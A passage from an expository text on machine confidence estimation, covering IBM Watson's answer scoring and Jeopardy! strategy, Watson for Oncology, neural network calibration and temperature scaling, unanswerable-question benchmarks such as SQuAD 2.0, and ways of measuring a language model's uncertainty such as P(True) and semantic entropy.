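Ferrucci and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. The first used a text search engine and treated the engine's scores as confidence. It found more right answers overall than the second method, but its right answers were spread almost evenly from its highest scores to its lowest, so the scores were little help in choosing which clues to answer. The second searched a database for the people and places in the clue. Its confidence was much more reliable when it found a match, but it found few. Watson needed to combine the first method's coverage with the second's reliable confidence.

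### How Watson calculated its confidence

IBM called the underlying software DeepQA. It first analysed the clue, looking especially for a word that indicated the type of answer, such as "country" or "maneuver". It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, without access to the web, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. For the rest, later steps could not recover the right answer, so the best outcome was for Watson not to answer.

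A quick filter reduced the list to about 100 candidates. For each one, the program searched again with the candidate added to the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs assessed the evidence it found. In an example from Ferrucci and colleagues, the clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and a search found a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counted matching words rated Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compared the sentence's grammar with the clue's favoured Nixon, because he received the pardon. Other scorers checked geography or dates, and a date scorer ruled out Thoreau, born in 1817, for a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in 1594.

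These scores were on different scales, and some were much more informative than others. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, describe how IBM combined them using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The program multiplies each score x by a weight β, adds the results to a constant β₀, and converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1:

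z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To take invented weights, suppose the constant is −4, a match with the right type of answer adds 2, and strong support from a passage adds 3. A candidate with both has a total of 1 and a confidence of 73%. A candidate with only the passage support has a confidence of 27%, and one with only the right type has 12%.

IBM obtained the real weights from about 25,000 old Jeopardy! clues. Running Watson on them produced 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, each with 550 scores and other features. IBM used an answer key to mark each pair right or wrong, and the training procedure searched for the weights that best separated the right candidates from the wrong ones.

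In Watson, as with certainty factors under Heckerman's interpretation, each piece of evidence multiplied the odds that the answer was right. But Watson's training procedure fitted all the weights together from results. If two scorers nearly always agreed, the procedure could divide the weight between them so that the same evidence did not count twice, an adjustment MYCIN's formula could not make.

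IBM trained separate models for different kinds of clue, such as puzzles and questions asking for a date, because a single set of weights would have treated every clue alike. The program also compared each candidate answer with the others. For example, being a country is strong evidence if only one candidate is a country, but weak evidence if most of them are.

A scorer often had no evidence to assess, for example when a clue contained no date. Gondek and colleagues added a marker for each missing score so that the training procedure could distinguish missing evidence from a score of zero, a distinction that MYCIN's certainty factors could not express. Better handling of missing scores, including this marker, raised the share of clues answered correctly by 2.4 percentage points. All their refinements together raised it by 4.5 points over all clues and by 5.9 points on the 70% of clues where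 Watson was most confident.

One training choice may have made Watson's confidence too high. Wrong candidate answers outnumbered right ones by about 94 to 1, and IBM gave each wrong answer half the weight of a right one because this worked best in tests. In a simple logistic model, halving that weight doubles the estimated odds that an answer is right, so a true chance of one in three comes out as 50%. Watson applied several models in succession, so the effect on its final figure is hard to predict, but its confidence was slightly too high around 50%.

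### Precision and the share of clues answered

IBM tracked progress by plotting the share of clues that Watson answered against its precision, the share of those answers that were right. Precision is 100% minus the selective risk, and each threshold gives one point on the curve. Ferrucci and colleagues report these points for the computer systems and for human champions:

| Player | Share of clues answered | Precision |
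|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during his 74 wins in a row | 62% | 92% |

On 100 clues of equal value, the 2008 version would have won money on 49 and lost money on 21, for a net gain equal to the value of 28 clues. The 2010 version would have had a net gain equal to the value of 49. It was also far faster, because IBM spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores. The early system took two hours to answer one question on a single processor, and the added cores cut that to between three and five seconds.

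The figures for people are not directly comparable with Watson's. They include only the clues on which the winner beat two opponents to the buzzer, and Jennings presumably knew some of the answers that others gave first. IBM tested Watson on old clues with no opponents. Still, Watson's precision had reached the range of human winners on test sets of more than 2,000 clues that it had not seen in training.

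Like the TREC score, these curves depend only on the order of the confidence values, so they cannot show whether the percentages were accurate enough for deciding when to buzz and how much to bet.

### A threshold that moved with the game

A contestant gains or loses the same amount on an ordinary clue, so the L/(1+L) rule gives a threshold of 50%. Watson usually used this threshold, as Lenchner explains in *Knowing what it knows*, an IBM blog post from the week of the televised match. The rule maximises the expected score, but a contestant is trying to beat two opponents, which sometimes calls for a different threshold.

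Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, had no proof that 50% was the best default confidence threshold for buzzing. Their later simulations favoured a lower threshold for the first buzz on a clue, since staying silent leaves the money for an opponent. But there were also reasons for caution, because Watson was slightly overconfident near 50% and many of its wrong answers at that level gave away the right one. For example, if a clue asks for a university in New Jersey and the host rejects Princeton, the next player can be fairly sure that the answer is Rutgers.

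The largest changes came near the end of a game. On the last clue, called Final Jeopardy, each contestant can bet any part of their score. A leader with more than twice the second player's score has what contestants call a lockout, and can guarantee a win by betting nothing.

In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, with one $800 clue left before Final Jeopardy. A right answer would give Watson a lockout, meaning a lead too large to overcome in Final Jeopardy. If Watson stayed silent, the second player could prevent a lockout only by answering correctly and reaching $14,300, which is more than half of $28,000. If Watson answered wrongly, it would drop to $27,200, half of which is $13,600, so the second player would still need a correct answer to prevent a lockout. A wrong answer would therefore not meaningfully hurt Watson's chances of winning, and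 the best confidence threshold for attempting the clue was zero.

Tesauro and colleagues also calculated the confidence threshold for a final $2,000 clue when the opponents had $13,000 and $6,600. If Watson's score was just below $13,000, it should answer if it was at least 12% confident. Just above $13,000, an error would cost it the lead, so it should answer only if it was at least 65% confident. In some positions, Watson led and could lose only by answering wrongly, so it would not buzz however confident it was. For the last five clues before Final Jeopardy, the program worked through the possible results of the current clue and simulated the rest of the game within a second or two.

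None of this changed Watson's estimate of its chance of being right. Like Chow's rule, Watson kept that estimate separate from the penalty for an error.

### What confidence added to the betting

A contestant who selects a clue called a Daily Double must bet before seeing it, and nobody else may answer. Watson therefore had to estimate its chance of answering correctly from the category and its record in that category. For instance, if it had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, the estimate was about 75%.

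Tesauro and colleagues used simulated games to measure the value of estimating Watson's chance of answering a Daily Double correctly in each category. Watson won 61% of the games when it followed sensible betting rules that ignored confidence. Using a neural network trained to evaluate the state of the game raised this to 64%, with the chance of a correct answer set to the same value for every Daily Double. Replacing that fixed value with the estimate for each category raised it to 67%, even though Watson typically found only one or two Daily Doubles in a game.

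The best amount to bet depended strongly on Watson's confidence. In one example, Watson had $11,000 and each opponent had $4,200. To maximise its chance of winning, it should have bet the minimum of $5 at 45% confidence, about $9,300 at 75%, and everything at 85%. Its confidence was 75%, and it answered correctly after betting $6,700. It bet less than $9,300 because IBM had programmed it to accept a slightly lower chance of winning to avoid a large loss.

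Choosing clues well mattered even more. In simulated matches against champions, Watson won 62.1% when it took the clues in a fixed order and 71.4% when it used the final strategy, which mainly searched for Daily Doubles. The simulations proved accurate. Before 55 practice games against former champions, they predicted that Watson would win 72.4%, and it won 70.9%. Because strategy affected the results, Watson's win record is a poor measure of how good its answers or its confidence were.

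### The answer panel and "Toronto"

In February 2011, Watson played a televised two-game match against Jennings and Brad Rutter, another of the show's most successful contestants. Watson won with a combined score of $77,147, ahead of Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

Viewers could see a panel with Watson's top three answers, its confidence in each, and a line marking the current threshold for buzzing. When Watson did not buzz, the panel usually showed why. Watson scored each answer separately, so the three percentages did not have to add up to 100%, and all three could be low if it had found little evidence for any answer.

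Watson's confidence in an answer did not reflect some evidence that any human contestant would have used. Watson could not hear, as Lenchner noted, so it could not take its opponents' answers into account. On a clue about the decade in which Oreo cookies first appeared, Jennings said the 1920s, and the host ruled this wrong. Watson then buzzed and gave the same answer.

Watson's best-known mistake came in Final Jeopardy at the end of the first game. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a hero of the Second World War and whose second-largest is named for a battle. The answer is Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Jennings and Rutter got it right. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks signalling low confidence. Its confidence was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago.

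On an ordinary clue, Watson would not have buzzed with a confidence of 14%. But in Final Jeopardy a blank answer loses the bet just as a wrong one does, so Watson's best option was to give its leading candidate, however weak. The mistake is a poor example of overconfidence, since a well-calibrated program would be wrong about 86% of the time at that confidence level. The question marks were useful because readers could not have known from the word "Toronto" alone that Watson's confidence was so low.

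Watson had bet only $947 of its $36,681. Contestants bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so the small bet could not have reflected its doubts about Toronto. Tesauro, in *Watson’s wagering strategies*, explains that the program predicted its chances in Final Jeopardy from the category's title, using its record on thousands of past categories. Tesauro and colleagues say its predicted confidence was unusually low for some subjects, including U.S. cities. Watson was also far ahead of its opponents, with a second game still to play.

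David Ferrucci, who led the project, later gave several reasons for the answer. The clue itself did not specify that the city was American, and Watson had learned in training to treat category titles as only weak evidence of the type of answer. This is generally sensible because many Jeopardy! titles are puns or only loosely related to the answers, but taking this title literally would have ruled out Toronto in Canada.

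### Beyond quiz clues

Watson's weights and confidence came from thousands of Jeopardy! clues, all written in one style and each with an accepted answer. To see whether the system could handle other questions, Ferrucci and colleagues ran it on some from TREC. In 2008, the version built for Jeopardy! got about 35% of them right, compared with more than 50% of Jeopardy! clues. IBM then added some components designed for TREC and retrained the ranking on TREC questions, which raised its TREC accuracy to more than 60%. In a second trial in 2010, a similar adaptation raised it from 51% to 67%.

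The method therefore transferred well, as long as IBM had labelled questions of the new kind. These trials measured how many answers were right, but did not show whether answers to which a system trained on Jeopardy! assigned 80% confidence would still be right 80% of the time on TREC or hospital questions.

IBM nevertheless made medicine one of Watson's main uses after the match. *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013) describes a diagnostic system that would list possible diseases, each with a confidence and supporting evidence, much like the quiz panel. The best-known commercial product, Watson for Oncology, suggested cancer treatments and marked them green for recommended, amber for consideration or red for not recommended. IBM developed it with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose specialists trained it.

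A colour is easy to read, but it does not show how often recommendations with that colour turn out well. Researchers usually tested the product by checking whether it agreed with doctors. In a 2018 study in *Annals of Oncology*, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues compared its suggestions with the decisions of a panel of specialists in India for 638 patients with breast cancer. They reported 93% agreement, counting any green or amber treatment as a match. They did not test whether patients did better on the green treatments than on the amber ones, which would have been closer to a test of confidence.

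In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in the health publication STAT that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the program suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this was part of a test and did not involve a real patient. According to the documents, the specialists had trained the program largely on invented cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The Jeopardy! system, by contrast, had learned from about 25,000 real clues with known answers. Because invented patients have no outcomes, their cases could teach the program which treatments the specialists preferred, but not how often those treatments worked.

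## Neural networks before chatbots: overconfidence and unanswerable questions

IBM trained a separate stage of Watson to calculate confidence from hundreds of hand-built scores. In the years after the match, researchers replaced most such systems with neural networks, which learn a whole task from examples and output a probability for every possible answer. If that probability was accurate, engineers could use it as the confidence without training a separate stage.

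### Why the output can be read as confidence

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers used in them. If the network has to choose among several options, the last layer gives each option k a raw score zₖ, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Softmax turns scores of 4, 2 and 1, for example, into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. With two options, it reduces to the logistic formula that IBM used for Watson. Unlike Watson's percentages, softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, even if none of the options is right.

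The reason to trust these numbers is the training penalty, since the formula alone would turn any set of scores into percentages, accurate or not. The penalty is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right option. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones. In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that the networks of the time were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks.

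### More accurate and less calibrated

Twelve years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this was no longer true. One comparison used CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, got 45% of the test images wrong, and its expected calibration error was 4.9%. ResNet, a 2016 design with 110 layers, got 28% wrong, but its calibration error was 16.5%, because its confidence was well above its accuracy. The difference was much smaller on a set with ten categories, where LeNet's calibration error was 3.0% and the newer networks' errors were between 3.3% and 4.6%.

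Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, and when they weakened a standard constraint that keeps a network's internal numbers small. They suggested an explanation but did not claim to have proved it. Training adjusts a network to minimise a penalty, and once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by raising its confidence in those answers towards 100%. That confidence is justified for the training images, but the network is just as sure about new images, many of which it gets wrong. In one training run, the penalty on test images rose late in training while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have continued training.

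### Temperature scaling

The remedy that worked best in most of their tests was also the simplest. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 moves them further apart. The option with the highest score remains the most probable at any temperature, so the network's answers do not change. After training, developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest average penalty on examples the network has not trained on.

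Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions, and its raw scores for the two options differ by either 4.4 or 2.2. On held-out questions, it is overconfident in both cases:

| Difference in scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Share right on held-out questions | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 75% | 75% |

Dividing the scores by 2 takes the square root of the odds. Odds of 81 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the same divisor corrects both levels of confidence. With two options, the order of the answers from most to least confident stays the same, so temperature scaling corrects calibration here without improving discrimination.

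For the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while the share of wrong answers stayed at 27.83%. It also cut the error from 6.6% to 1.8% for a network that judged whether film reviews were positive. More flexible methods often did worse. One of them fitted about 10,000 numbers to 5,000 held-out images from CIFAR-100 and raised the calibration error to 25.5% because it fitted noise in that sample.

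*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective way to correct a trained classifier. It adds that a single temperature may not be enough when overconfidence varies between classes or kinds of input.

### Questions written to have no answer

Calibration research mostly used tasks in which one of the options was always right. The main test of reading comprehension, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), was similar. It consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and a program answers each one by selecting a span of words from the paragraph. In the first version, from 2016, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a program could do well by choosing the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported that answer.

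*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, wrote them. Each question had to be about things mentioned in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a decoy, a wrong answer of the right type. The workers saw the original questions as examples, which made the new ones look similar. One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act and an unnamed 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. A worker asked for the treaty's name and marked the Act as the decoy.

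Checking whether an answer is missing is much easier in a single paragraph than in the huge collection of articles used in the TREC contests. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the new questions and found that 93 were truly unanswerable. Many of the new questions reversed a word's meaning or swapped a name, date or number, for example by asking about a fourth report when the text described the third.

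### Scoring "no answer" against the best span

Softmax over the spans in a paragraph has no option for "no answer", so researchers added one. A typical network scores every word as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, and a span's score is its first word's start score plus its last word's end score. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) added an imaginary position with a learned score b for both start and end. The network gives no answer if the best span scores less than 2b, so the same threshold on the raw score applies to all questions.

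*BERT* (2018) describes a language model from Google that makes the no-answer score depend on the question and the paragraph. BERT calculates it at a special marker placed before the text, and gives an answer only if

score of best span > score of no answer + τ

The developers choose the threshold τ that gives the best results on held-out questions. Correctly reporting that a question has no answer earns full marks, while a wrong answer and a mistaken "no answer" both earn nothing. The chosen threshold therefore doesn't account for any extra harm from misleading a user.

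Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three existing designs, training each on the version it would face. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct words:

| Answers from | First version | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best program tested | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| A program that always reports "no answer" | 0 | 48.9 |

The best program lost almost 20 points, while people lost less than 2. When the program answered an unanswerable question, it chose exactly the crowdworker's decoy 55% of the time. The human-written questions were also much harder than ones made by automatically swapping names, numbers and other words. The same design scored 89.6 on a test set that used the automatically generated questions, compared with 67.6 on the matching part of SQuAD 2.0.

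The gap did not last long. BERT scored 83.1 within months, and by 2020 the best models had passed the human score.

### Clues in the wording

High scores on SQuAD 2.0 did not show that a model could recognise unanswerable questions outside that dataset. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never". They negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never gave the negated question the same answer as the original, while models trained on four other datasets usually did. The SQuAD 2.0 model could have produced this result without understanding negation, by declining to answer whenever a question contained one of those words.

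Such clues explain only part of the high scores. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), a model that saw the question but not the paragraph predicted whether SQuAD 2.0 questions were answerable with 63% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. By this measure, the crowdworkers' wording gave away fairly little. The same method reached over 70% on two collections of questions from real users, though these figures also depend on how common unanswerable questions are in each collection.

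Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, wrote simple questions about events described in single sentences. For "He was arrested for his crimes", they asked, "When was the arrest?" The sentence contains no date or time that a model could mistake for the answer. A BERT model that correctly declined 78% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 declined only 28% of questions like this one. When the sentence contained a time or place that could be mistaken for the answer, the model declined 21%.

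Sulem and colleagues got better results by first training the model to judge whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The model then declined 76% of the questions without a decoy and 46% of those with one. This suggests that much of the failure came from training on SQuAD 2.0, and that training the model to check evidence could correct some of it.

Training on unanswerable questions could also make models decline answerable ones. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) added a misleading sentence to paragraphs that still contained the answer. For a question about the body of water to the east, the Colorado River, the added sentence described one to the west. Three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 switched from a right answer to "unanswerable" on 15–20% of all answerable questions.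 When Tran and colleagues removed the option to decline, the SQuAD 2.0 models did better on the altered paragraphs than models trained on the first version of SQuAD. The SQuAD 2.0 models' second choice, behind "unanswerable", had often been right.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Guo and colleagues assumed that later inputs would come from the same source as the held-out examples used to choose the temperature. But users often ask questions unlike those in the training data, a problem that researchers call domain shift or distribution shift. In a large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues found that calibration error increased under such shifts. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the error still increased for every image model tested, even after temperature scaling.

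Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured how questions unlike the training data affect a model's decision to answer. They trained BERT on the first version of SQuAD, then tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other collections, which included trivia and questions about news articles. All the questions had answers. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but 18% to 48% of those from the other collections.

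The model's own probabilities were lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough. At 60% confidence, about 80% of its answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 45% of its answers to unfamiliar questions. Rescaling the probabilities with a single temperature could not fix this, because the confidence was too low for one group and too high for the other. With a single confidence threshold, the model would answer too many unfamiliar questions and too few familiar ones.

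Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a calibrator, a separate program that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It used seven pieces of information: the model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one of the other collections, then tested it on a mixture containing a collection it had not seen. The table shows the average coverage over all 20 combinations when the system had to get 80% or 90% of its answers right:

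| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with 2,000 unfamiliar questions added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect separation of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

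Out of 1,000 questions, the best calibrator let the system answer 79 more than the model's own probability did, with the same 20% error rate on the questions answered. Examples from an unfamiliar collection other than the one in the test helped the calibrator, especially when the two collections were similar. It was still far from perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones, particularly when the system had to be 90% accurate on the questions it answered.

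The 80% average also combines very different results for the two kinds of question. With the calibrator, 89% of the answers to SQuAD questions were right, but only 60% of the answers to unfamiliar ones were. Nearly all the extra coverage came from SQuAD questions. However, the scoring counted some acceptable answers as wrong. When Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident "errors" from one pairing of collections, they found that 62 were acceptable but did not exactly match the official answer.

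The calibrator relied partly on a surface clue, the length of the passage. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible wrong answers, but typical lengths also differ between the collections, so length helps indicate where a question came from. A new source with short passages and difficult questions could therefore mislead the calibrator.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could identify the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. With the best threshold, the calibrator scored 54.0 and the model's own probability scored 53.1, barely above the 48.9 from giving the same response to every question. Training the model on SQuAD 2.0 barely changed how well it chose which answerable questions to attempt. The label "unanswerable" is the same for every model, so a model cannot learn from it which answerable questions it is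 likely to get wrong.

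## Reading a language model's uncertainty from its outputs

The networks tested on SQuAD chose an answer from the words of a paragraph, so softmax could give every candidate a probability. A chatbot writes its own answers, and nobody can list every possible reply. Researchers have estimated its confidence mainly from the probabilities of the tokens it writes, the agreement between several of its answers to the same question, and the figure it outputs when asked how sure it is.

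### The probability of a written answer

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens already written:

P(s|x) = P(s₁|x) × P(s₂|s₁, x) × P(s₃|s₁, s₂, x) × …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is their product, about 0.68. In practice, programs add the logarithms instead, to avoid multiplying very small numbers.

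The model already calculates these probabilities to write its answer, so using them takes almost no extra computation. But outsiders can't always get them. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* that many companies now offer their models only through restricted interfaces, which makes it harder to use any method that needs more than the text the model writes.

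Multiplying also penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of five tokens scores 77% and one of twenty tokens scores 36%, though the longer one may be just as likely to be right. A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers 95%. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, say this has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. An average can also hide doubt about the one token that matters. If a model is 99% sure of every token in a twenty-token sentence except a year, which has a probability of 30%, the average is still 93%.

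A language model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 30%, "France's capital Paris" 15%, and wrong answers the remaining 5%. The correct replies total 95%, but the most likely one has a probability of only 50%. The more ways there are to phrase an answer, the less useful the probability of any one phrasing is for judging whether the answer is right.

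Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because the answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used such questions to test models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options, the probabilities the largest models gave each letter were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. To use that option properly, a model has to judge whether each of the other answers is right, rather than only which is best.

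These models had only been pretrained. Versions trained further on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on three tests.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues then used the multiple-choice format to measure a model's confidence in its free-text answers. They had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability that the model gave to "(A)" is called P(True). It does not depend on how many ways the answer can be phrased, and it takes only one more short query.

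They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, the missing last words of story passages, school maths problems and short Python programs. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% with no examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 worked examples. The examples did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with the size of the model.

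Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking whether one of them was correct also helped, though it required generating the extra answers. If the five answers for the third US president include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, the model can compare Monroe with the alternatives. The improvement was clear on short answers but smaller on maths solutions and programs.

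In any self-check, the same network produces the answer and judges it, so whatever made an error likely the first time may also make the check miss it. Kadavath and colleagues saw signs of this in models of every size, which were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model.

### Predicting whether a model will know

P(True) requires an answer to check. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". A system could use P(IK) to decide, before writing an answer, whether to decline or search for a source.

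In one method, researchers had a language model write 30 answers to each training question and marked them against an answer key. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "known" and 10 labelled "unknown" to the training data. They then added an extra output to the network and trained the whole network to predict the label. Because the training penalty was a proper scoring rule, the best prediction for this question was a 67% chance of "known". The training took a lot of computation, but afterwards the model could make a prediction after reading a question once.

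The table compares a predictor trained only on trivia with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story endings and Python. Neither was trained on the school maths problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story endings | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
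| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. The trivia predictor was very good at separating arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it could not, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the predictor trained on all four tasks. On story endings, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50%. Kamath's calibrator also struggled with unfamiliar questions, and in both cases training on more kinds of question helped.

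A high P(IK) does not necessarily mean that the model has the relevant knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three quarters of the time if it picked at random. The predictor may also learn which questions are hard for everyone rather than what this model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability that had trained on different text. Each predicted its own results slightly better than the other's.

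### Agreement in meaning

A person who gives a different answer each time they are asked the same question is probably guessing. Farquhar and colleagues applied this idea to language models to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to choose each token. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for instance, a model sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

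Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps. The program first asks the model the same question several times, ten in their main experiments, with random variation in the choice of tokens. It then groups answers that mean the same thing. To decide this, a second language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together. Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, scales the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculates the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

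SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) × ln P(c|x)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(c|x) is the probability of meaning c. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace them. This simpler version did about as well.

Suppose ten answers fall into three groups, with six in one, three in another and one in the last. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

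The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the highest possible value, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether or not they are correct.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using 400 test questions from each of five collections. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches and simple maths. They withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them. GPT-4 marked each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and collection:

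| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sample answers and worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the token sequences, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The methods in the first and third rows start from the same sampled answers, so the gap of about 0.10 between them comes from grouping the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy also scored consistently across model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81. It needed no labelled examples, while the trained classifier did, and the classifier performed worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions.

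The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the model makes every time. If the training text repeats a popular misconception, all ten answers may contain it, in which case the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that they did not design the method for such errors, though these counted as failures in the test.

The grouping step can also go wrong. In one case, a model said in some samples that a satellite television service launched "in 1998" and in others "on 1 October 1998". The program put these answers in different groups and reported uncertainty, even though they were compatible and the question probably needed only the year. Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the result can also depend on the order of the answers. This is because the program compares each new answer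 with only one member of each group, and the judge may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds to that. For some uses, the extra computation is well worth it to avoid an error, but it would be hard to justify for every message to a popular chatbot.

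### Confidence in words and numbers

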